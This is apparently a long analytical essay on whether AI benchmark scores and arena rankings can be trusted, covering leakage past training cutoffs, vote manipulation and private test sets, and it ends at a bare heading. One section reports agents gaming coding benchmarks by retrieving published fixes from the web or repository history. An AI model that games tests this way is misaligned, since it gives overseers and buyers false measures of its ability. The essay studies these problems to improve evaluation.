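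It is too late to do this with SWE-bench Verified because all its tasks are public. The closest substitute would be repeating the GSM1k approach with new issues from the same 12 projects, the same kind of expert review and a single harness. The new issues might be harder or easier than the old ones, but that should affect similarly able models about equally. If two such models changed places by more than chance would explain, the most likely reason would be that one had more exposure to the old issues.

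## Does a date after the cutoff mean the answer is unseen?

Post-cutoff tests are meant to make this kind of investigation unnecessary, because a model can't have trained on answers that didn't exist yet. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rely on this only for a frozen model, meaning one that gets no further training after its cutoff and has no search tools. Someone comparing commercial models usually can't confirm that training stopped at the cutoff, and agents that search the web or explore a code repository don't meet the no-search condition.

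### What a stated cutoff can miss

Developers first train a model on general text, then teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, and the material for these later stages can be newer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a test for agents that search the web, warns that later training can add major news events to a model within days. If a published cutoff describes only the first stage, it is too early to use for choosing test questions.

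A developer can also update a model without renaming it or announcing the change. The cutoff a tester looked up in March may then be wrong by June. Testing a dated version, where the developer offers one, reduces this risk.

Some cutoffs are vague or missing. Zhang and Stadie had only a year, 2026, as the cutoff for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They compared its forecasts for the periods before and after July 2025, but it could have trained on the outcomes from both periods. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the release date for models with no published cutoff, which is safe if the model hasn't changed since its release.

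A known cutoff helps only if testers apply it. In December 2025, SWE-bench-Live added results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 to its website, with a warning that Claude "might have seen the ground truth" because its knowledge cutoff was July 2025. The site's leaderboard covers a frozen selection of tasks from January 2024 to April 2025. If the new results are for that selection, Claude could have trained on the answers to all of the tasks.

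July 2025 may not be late enough either, because it is the knowledge cutoff and the training data may run later. The project's software lets testers choose a range of months, so they can restrict a comparison to tasks from well after July.

### New questions with old answers

The date on a question can also be misleading. A software issue may stay open for months while programmers discuss it, and someone may post a working fix long before the maintainers merge one. If the tester dates the task by the merge, a model with an earlier cutoff may still have been trained on the fix. Forecasting questions have a similar problem when the outcome is nearly certain before the official date.

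A new question may also repeat an old one. A contest organiser can unknowingly reuse an idea from an earlier contest. Angulo and colleagues point out that a date rule does not exclude a new item built on a familiar template.

*LiveBrowseComp* checks directly for old answers. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. Verifiers searched for older pages with the same information, and dropped a question if those pages could replace all its recent sources. The benchmark also excludes major news events in favor of obscure facts, such as details of minor sports matches or earthquake records.

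The team then asked models the questions with search switched off, and every model got less than 2% right. On BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind, one model, given four attempts at each question, answered 44.5% correctly without searching. A score near zero without tools is good evidence that a model doesn't already know the answers, whatever its developer says about the cutoff. This check only works for questions of fact, because a model that solves a programming problem unaided may have memorised the solution or may be good at programming.

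With search on, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower on the new test than on BrowseComp, and their rankings on older tests no longer reliably predicted their rankings on the new one. People needed about the same effort for both tests, so harder questions probably don't explain the whole drop.

### Why a drop after the cutoff is ambiguous

For most tests, researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model trained on the older answers, it should do better on the older questions. But it may do worse on the newer ones because they are harder, or because they require knowledge that didn't exist when training ended. If the newer questions are easier, they can hide a leak by raising the model's score after the cutoff.

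For LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues collected 2,756 cases in English and Chinese from online medical communities, all posted since January 2023. One AI model turns verified physicians' advice into a list of criteria, and another marks the tested model's answer against them. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on the cases posted after their own cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2.

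The full set includes the post-cutoff cases, so these figures understate the difference between old and new cases. But the 32 drops aren't 32 separate pieces of evidence for leakage, because many of the models were tested on the same recent cases. One unusually hard batch could have lowered most of their scores.

Outdated knowledge is another possible cause. Yan and colleagues gave six models the cases from January 2026, first without help and then with relevant medical texts retrieved for them.

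| Model | Full set | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Retrieval recovered more than half of the drop for every model except GPT-5.2. This suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the drop, but the team did not test retrieval on the older cases. If retrieval would have raised those scores just as much, its benefit is weak evidence about why the models did worse on the new cases. The team also examined the leading models' 100 worst answers and attributed at most 8% of the errors to gaps in knowledge. Failure to consider the patient's circumstances was far more common.

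Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, found no sharp drop. Their test has 322 programming-contest problems in which the program must discover hidden information using a limited number of queries. For each year, they averaged a model's scores on problems from that year or later. If leaked problems from one period had raised the average, it should fall abruptly once that period is excluded. For all six models they checked, the average changed gradually.

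This rules out only some kinds of leakage. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems from each year from 2019 to 2025, and a model scores 50% on the leaked problems from before 2025 and 40% on the clean ones from 2025. Its average is 48.6% on all the problems, 46.7% on those from 2023 onwards, 45% on those from 2024 onwards and 40% on those from 2025 alone. Averaging this way makes a sudden ten-point drop look like a gradual decline, and a cutoff in the middle of a year would smooth it further.

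### Rewriting can remove the drop

Whether scores fall after the cutoff also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models showed no general drop after their cutoffs, and on average they scored 2.2 points higher on the newer papers.

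The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. An AI judge marked the answers, and the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. On similar questions from another collection of papers, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower. A model that remembers an abstract has a direct advantage on these questions because the abstract contains the exact missing words.

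Rewriting had a similar effect on existing tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on LiveCodeBench problems dated after their cutoffs, but not when a model had reworded the problems and kept the solutions the same. On questions about news events, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0, so rewording doesn't always remove most of the drop.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public, on 40 papers from that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. This suggests that rewriting makes it harder for a model to use what it has read, at least when the question differs this much from the original text. In Singh's experiment, however, rewording removed little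 of the benefit.

Finding no drop in scores is therefore weak evidence that a test is clean. The newer papers' questions were slightly easier, perhaps because a larger share of the results were trivial, and this could have hidden a gain of about two points from leakage. The same caution applies to ArXivMath, whose questions also come from a language model. Steady scores before and after a model's release suggest that leakage had no large effect, but they can't rule out a small advantage for one of two closely matched models.

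### Separating leakage from recent knowledge

Zhang and Stadie studied backtesting, which means asking a model to forecast events whose outcomes people already know. They first ran the usual before-and-after comparison on data where leakage should be impossible, using five leading models and only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how far its forecasts beat those of a human crowd in each half.

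Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half. This is more likely because a model's training data is less out of date shortly after its cutoff than a year later than because of leakage, although an auditor would normally read the difference as a sign of leakage. This conclusion depends on the stated cutoffs being right. If the developers used newer data in later training, some of the difference could be leakage. But when the researchers scored all five models over the same period, the differences shrank together, which is hard to explain by separate leaks in each model.

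They also prove that scores alone can't settle the matter. Before the cutoff, a tester observes

observed error = honest error − reduction due to leakage

and any increase in the last term can be matched by an increase in the honest error. Suppose the average error is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no other information, leakage could have reduced it by nothing or by as much as 0.85. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't narrow that range.

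An accurate cutoff date is one kind of outside information that can help detect leakage. A model's ability to answer without leaked information should change gradually with the date of the question, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden change in score at the cutoff is therefore evidence of leakage, although it measures the effect only for questions near that date.

The other is a clean control, a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the audited model scores 70% on questions from before its cutoff and 60% on later ones, while the control falls from 55% to 49% on the same questions. The control's six-point drop measures the effect of time, so leakage accounts for the other four points of the audited model's ten-point drop, and its adjusted score on the older questions is 66%. The control can be weaker overall, but time has to affect both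 models equally. A control that knows too little about recent events will hardly decline at all, and the method will then count the audited model's normal decline as leakage.

The researchers tested both methods by creating a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's reports gave the outcomes. At the artificial cutoff, the score changed by 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other, so the method detected the leak. But the real advantage averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the outcomes were "no", and the leaked copy had learned to favour "no" on later questions too, which lowered its score after the cutoff and exaggerated the change.

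A vague memory of the outcome can reduce a model's error almost as much as a perfect one. The error here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance and the event happens, the error is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

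In real models, the researchers found a clear change at the stated cutoff only for GPT-5.5, in December 2025. That result depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies didn't confirm it. Five other models looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the evidence disappeared when the researchers used a matched control. The method could easily have missed smaller leaks.

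The LiveCodeBench results are more useful for choosing a coding model. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o scored about 9.0 points higher on problems from just before its cutoff than on problems from just after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant change at the other's cutoff. This supports the premise of post-cutoff tests, at least for contest problems with reliable dates. A nine-point difference is more than enough to reverse the order of close rivals.

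### Answers found during the test

A recent date does not protect a test from an agent that can look up the answer. SWE-rebench and similar tests use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so each answer is public before the test item exists.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, a programming software company. An AI auditor read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had succeeded. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Usually the agent had found the merged change or the repaired file on the web. In 9% of all runs, it had searched the repository's history, which still contained the later change that fixed the fault.

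Jain's team then removed the later history and restricted network access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If lookups explain all of Opus's drop, it could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without copying. In the similar case in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, that share was about two thirds.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions changed the ranking:

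| Model and setting | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Among these five, Opus 4.6 rises from last place to second, and Composer drops from second place to last. The restricted scores better measure the ability to repair code unaided, but some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain also found that agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

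Measured effects are smaller for agents that answer medical questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports score inflation of up to 4%, or about six questions, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the study's main agent could find answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 90.2% of the questions where its searches found no trace of the benchmark. If the two groups are equally hard, finding the answers raised its overall score by a little under two points.

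Testers have three main defences, none of them complete. One is to delete the repository's history before the agent starts and restore it for marking. In Jain's setup, the agent sees a project with a single entry in its history. Other clues may still remain. In one task from 2019, the test environment included a newer copy of the faulty program, in which the fault no longer occurred. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

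Testers can also restrict network access. Jain's team allowed connections only to approved sites where programmers download software packages. Testers should also block any version of the project released after the fault was reported, because it may already contain the fix. Isolation failed in one test in July 2026, so a closed network doesn't prove that no answers got in.

Finally, testers can read the records of each run, which Angulo and colleagues consider essential. AI auditors make this practical for hundreds of long runs, but they miss some cases. When compared with human labels, the detector in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* found 83% of the leaked answers. SWE-bench (2025) used a simpler method, searching submitted solutions for exact copies of the reference fix after removing comments. This method needs no record of the run, but it misses reworded copies and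 doesn't show whether the model looked up the fix, remembered it or wrote the same few lines independently.

### How long a new question stays clean

A question newer than all of a model's training data stays unseen as long as the model is frozen and cannot search the web. If an agent has open web access, the question may be compromised from the start, because the answer can be online before anybody writes the question. The next model may also have trained on the question, since its developer could have collected it soon after publication.

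*LiveBrowseComp* treats 90 days as comfortably longer than the usual delay before new material enters training data, but it doesn't measure that delay. The 90 days also don't protect published questions, because a developer could collect those on the day they appear. ArXivMath's three-month limit and the six-month updates of LiveBench and InteractBench are reasonable schedules, but they aren't based on measurements of how long questions stay out of training data.

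Answers to older tests are easier to find by searching. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions but only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer medical test. The two tests also differ in their sources, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly answers spread.

LiveBrowseComp could supply better evidence, because its makers keep archived copies of the questions. Researchers could give each new model the same 335 questions with search switched off, along with similar unpublished questions from the same weeks. If scores rose equally on both sets, the models would have learned about the events. If scores rose only on the published set, the questions would have leaked, and the first model with that gap would put an upper limit on how long they had stayed out of training data. Coding tests would need a separate measurement, since a model can solve a new task without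 having seen the answer.

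## Do live votes reward better models or models fitted to the arena?

An arena avoids most of these problems with dates because it has no answer key. But a developer can still learn what voters like and train a model to produce it, or enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

The most detailed criticism of Chatbot Arena on these points is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the site. They began investigating after noticing that one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals. Their data covered about two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025 and included 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena answered the main claims one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

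### Private tests before a release

To find out which developers were testing unreleased models under code names, the Cohere team collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. The team traced 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 in the separate image arena. The team found none from academic labs.

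These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. They also cover the three months just before Meta released Llama 4, so they may overstate how much Meta usually tested compared with others.

The team describes the arrangement as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. However, it also promised to say explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests the published rules had not made this clear.

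Nobody disputes that large companies tested many versions privately. The evidence of favouritism is weaker, since smaller labs may have had fewer versions to test, and some may not have known that they could test privately.

### How much the best of several scores owes to luck

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what you would get from 1,200 votes between evenly matched models. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high, and with 27 versions, about 20 points too high. A rival that is really ten points better but enters only one version will then usually rank lower.

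Votes cast after the release correct this, because the luck doesn't carry over to new voters. How quickly they correct it depends on what the operator does with the old votes.

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from publishing the best score | Gain left after adding an equal number of fresh votes | Gain left if only fresh votes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
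| 10 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

If the operator counts only fresh votes, the average gain disappears at once, although the new score has its own random error. If the operator adds fresh votes to the old ones, the gain shrinks gradually. For example, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 1,200 old ones reduces a 15-point gain to about six points.

LMArena's statement that the bias fades as votes accumulate is consistent with the second method. But Arena can also discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards.

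Estimates of the gain from testing several versions differ widely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures from simulations, about 100 points for testing ten versions and about 50 for testing 20. LMArena objected that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of about six points, so the best of 50 would gain about 14 points, or somewhat less if many votes were ties. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 27 points, which would require real differences between the versions as well as luck. Neither side published the scores of the versions that Meta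 or Google tested, which would show how much real versions differ.

In one of two small experiments on the site, the Cohere team entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise. With intervals this wide, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds about six points on average.

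The other experiment used two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlapped too, but chance alone would rarely produce a 38-point gap, so part of the difference was probably real.

Fresh votes do not remove real differences in how well versions of a model please voters. Suppose ten versions differ in this by a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score has a random error with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring version will score about 22 points above the average version, and about 11 of those points will remain when new votes are collected after the release.

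LMArena defends this as a benefit of the site, arguing that any substantial gain has to come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. That argument is reasonable for a company choosing a chatbot for the general public. But a company that needs a model to check contracts may be worse off, because the developer could have rejected a version that was better at contracts but less popular with voters.

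### Unequal exposure and removed models

The Cohere team also found that the site showed some developers' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it deliberately showed the best models more often, and that the largest labs often had several of them. LMArena later corrected the ratings for unequal exposure, but this doesn't change how much data each developer receives.

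LMArena disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%. The two totals are close, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about which models to call open.

According to the team, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without any announcement, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 243. Removal affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

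Removing models can distort a ranking if users' prompts change afterwards. In one of the team's simulations, four models competed on two kinds of task, and the second kind became more common over time. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. The team invented the models' win rates, so the simulation doesn't show that this happened on the site.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) deleted every vote involving the most influential model from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Another 28 models changed rank, one of them by ten places, but more than 98% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Deleting a model's votes is a harsher test than retiring the model, which needn't erase its past results.

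The Cohere team made five recommendations. By October 2026, Arena had adopted one fully and one in part.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Not adopted: results for unreleased versions stay private |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, as capacity allows |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Not adopted: Arena may retire a model when a newer, or a cheaper and better, one exists |
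| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly: most public models have equal chances, and a correction adjusts the ratings |
| List every model removed | Adopted: Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also changed how it labels scores from private tests. LMArena first promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, Arena has used a "preliminary" label for every model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena doesn't specify how many.

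### When the ranked version was not the released one

In April 2025, a Llama 4 model appeared in the ranking as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site said that Meta had customised this version to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what it expected of developers. The site released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for the public to examine, added the publicly downloadable version to be scored separately, and promised to tighten its rules.

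Collecting more votes would not have solved this problem because, even if every vote was honest and the score was accurate, a buyer who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model from the one users had voted on. The episode also shows that a large developer thought it worthwhile to build a version specially for human preference.

Arena now requires written confirmation for early scores, which addresses the substitution but doesn't stop a developer from tuning the model it sells in the same way. The ranking would then correctly show which model voters prefer, but could still mislead a buyer with other needs.

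### Tuning without an answer key

An arena's prompts show a developer what people ask, and its votes show which answers they like. The developer can then train a model on the winning answers, or use more training material on the topics and in the languages that come up most often.

Some developers receive much more of this information than others. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the site sends to that model. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, also allowed developers who tested an unreleased model to get a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Testing more versions brings in more prompts. The Cohere team collected 5.9% of prompts with one version and 19.4% with three.

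To measure the benefit, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model separately on three data mixtures that differed only in their share of arena conversations. It then compared each trained model with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
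| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. That objection is sound because, although Arena-Hard scores normally follow the site's ranking closely, they may not do so for a model trained on the site's own data.

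The researchers treat the slightly lower MMLU scores as a sign that the model had overfitted to the arena. This is weak evidence, because MMLU mainly measures stored knowledge, which brief training on conversations would hardly improve even if it made the model a better assistant. A better check would use everyday requests from people who had never used the arena. If the model improved just as much on those, the training had made it more useful in general.

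Repeated prompts make it easier to tune a model to the arena. Cohere's records cover 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates reduced the total by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word.

The effect on a rating may be small. Suppose 7.3% of one month's votes are on prompts that a developer has already seen, and practice raises its model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 60%. The model's overall win rate then rises from 50% to 50.7%, which adds about five rating points. That could change the order of two leading models, but it would matter little between models whose ratings are further apart. Arena's later limit on votes for common prompts should reduce the gain, but it can't affect what a developer learns from the other prompts about voters' general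 tastes.

### What wins a vote

Longer answers tend to win. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares ten models using human votes and benchmarks, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. After the researchers adjusted for style, lists and bold text had larger effects than length, and headings had no effect. The adjustment also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208.

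Even so, the adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the length of a model's typical answer, compared with 0.78 before the adjustment. Either the better models also write more, or the adjustment missed part of the effect of length. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, so the votes reflected more than length. With only ten models, all these correlations are rough.

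*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from compar:IA, the French government's arena. It estimates the effects of formatting, length and language together and finds that many of them overlap. Long answers often contain lists and bold text, so a study that measures only length will attribute some of the effect of that formatting to length.

*compar:IA* (2026), by the French arena's operators, gives a simpler explanation. Some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. Confident or conversational answers may also beat more cautious ones with equally good information.

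Agreeableness is harder to measure than the number of bullet points, and Arena's original style control doesn't adjust for it. A model that wins votes by agreeing with users therefore keeps the whole advantage. The weak link between accuracy and ratings in Arena's July 2026 check suggests that voters also miss errors. For agents, Arena now has a separate Alignment Index for problems such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished.

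Style influences votes more on easy prompts, because both models are likely to answer them correctly. Suppose 70% of prompts are easy, and the stronger model wins 60% of votes on the rest. If the two models are equally pleasant to read, the stronger one wins 53% of all votes and leads by 21 rating points. If the weaker model's style wins it 55% of votes on the easy prompts, the stronger model's share falls to 49.5%, putting it behind. Arena's Hard or Expert ranking is therefore more useful to a buyer with difficult work.

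The voters also differ from the general public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards software developers, with an interest in puzzles and mathematics. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. At the time, the site also rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters, so it could not test how well models handled long documents.

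The mix of users changes too. Russian prompts rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, which would help a model that is good at Russian even if the models stayed the same.

### How easily can someone move a ranking?

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied how a dishonest developer or its supporters could manipulate an arena's rankings. They used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and simulated three kinds of manipulation: false votes, extra entries for other models, and honest votes on prompts chosen to suit one model.

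Each kind could raise some models by 15 to 20 places. Combining extra entries with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten this way. Most effects were smaller, and extra entries alone typically added one to seven places. Models already near the top were harder to move with false votes.

The largest gains in rank took up to 10,000 false votes, a tenth of the dataset, while moving up two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of real votes, so the same small move in Arena's text ranking, which has 9.2 million votes, might take about 185,000 false votes. Specialised rankings with around 100,000 votes are much easier to manipulate.

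For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test any of this on the live site. Their main results for false votes also assume the voter can identify the unnamed models. They found this was often possible, but a mistaken guess would weaken the effect. The live site has other protections, including bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and the filter for abnormal voters.

Some safeguards are straightforward:

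- An operator can limit how many similar models a developer enters.
- It can require voters to log in, and look for accounts whose votes always help the same model.
- It can group prompts by language or subject and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of prompts of one kind has little effect.

The last of these matters most for chosen prompts, because the votes themselves are honest and a search for false ones would find nothing.

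Fleisig and colleagues tested a change to the rating formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to eight, but the average gain hardly changed, rising from 2.7 places to 2.8. The change therefore limits the largest gains but not small ones. The Pacific state of Nauru uses a voting system with this kind of weighting, and researchers have found that tactical voting and nomination work less well there than in Kiribati, which uses the unweighted version for some elections.

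Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three of 57,477 votes, or deleting five, was enough to put a different model first. They chose these votes with full knowledge of the data, and random changes hardly affected the ranking. Models had about 1,800 votes each on average, and three reversed votes would move such a model's rating by only a point or two, so the original leader must have been barely ahead.

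They also counted how many changes it took to move one model's whole confidence interval above another's. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. A reader who treats models with overlapping intervals as tied is therefore much harder to mislead than one who looks only at first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that operators run this kind of check, and delay an update or collect more votes when a few comparisons decide the order.

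### Who pays for the ranking

Arena sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and had more than tripled by October, when investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

The notes to TechCrunch's podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describe the ranked companies as Arena's "backers" and raise the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. The report on the October funding round names none of the three as investors, so "backers" may mean customers.

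Arena answers that its public ranking is separate from its business. Web Directions' *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a summary of an interview with co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes the ranking as a "charity" and a loss leader, and says companies cannot pay to have a model listed or removed. Arena also has a commercial reason to protect the ranking, since its evaluations would be worth less if buyers stopped trusting the ranking.

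There is no evidence here that Arena has altered a score for a customer, but a customer can still benefit. Arena sells evaluations based on human feedback, so a company that pays for more feedback from Arena's users can learn more about what those users like. The same users' votes determine how its models rank.

Arena also makes choices that affect the results, such as how to measure an agent's performance. Outsiders can't see which alternatives it considered or whether any customers asked for a change.

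Arena could ease these concerns by publishing which ranked developers are its paying customers and how many versions each one tested before a release. The Cohere team asked for the version counts in 2025. Readers could use them to estimate how much of an early score might be luck. For a developer that had tested 27 versions, with about 1,200 votes each, luck might account for up to about 20 points.

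## Can a secret test be trusted by people who cannot see it?

Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work. The owner of a private test set may publish only scores. Readers then can't tell whether the official answers are right, whether the choice of questions favours one developer, or whether a developer has already seen the questions. If the owner publishes the questions to settle these doubts, developers can train their next models on them.

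FrontierMath, the mostly unpublished set of mathematics problems, contained far more errors than its makers realised. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created it with the help of professional mathematicians. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a review that used AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. For the repaired version released in June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

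Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all the models' scores rose after the corrections and their ranking stayed broadly similar. The errors had mostly lowered every model's score rather than favouring one developer, but a buyer could not have known that before the audit.

Publishing FrontierMath's problems might not have exposed the errors in them sooner. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks when it audited SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had been public since 2024. But anyone with the skill could have done that audit, whereas only people with access could check FrontierMath.

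### What a developer's servers receive

A tester's question to a closed model travels over an encrypted connection, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer therefore receives the questions in plain text. Software on the servers may save them to trace faults or detect misuse. The official answers stay with the tester, but the saved record also contains the model's answers, many of which may be right.

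The developer may also recognise the tester's account. It could then give the tester's questions extra computing power or send them to a different model, and the tester would see only the answers.

A contract can forbid both practices and make deliberate cheating riskier by giving the tester a legal claim if the developer breaks it. But it only proves what the developer promised, and the evidence of a breach would be on the developer's own computers. A no-logging arrangement goes further because engineers set the system not to save prompts. However, outsiders can't see those settings, and a copy may still be saved elsewhere in the system, such as in a crash report. An inspector could confirm the settings on a given day but could hardly prove that no copy exists anywhere.

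Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, write that such safeguards have long kept test prompts confidential. They may be right, but Google has an interest in the claim and outsiders have no good way to confirm it. Trask and colleagues also accept that prompts could still leak into training by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for the testers, it is hard to fully trust their independence or results.

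*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a careful version of the usual arrangement. Epoch's staff typed the hardest FrontierMath problems into an AI system for mathematicians and collected the answers themselves. The system's developers did not see the problems or watch the workspaces during the test. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. The problems still passed through the developers' software, so keeping them secret depended on the developers keeping their word.

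### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

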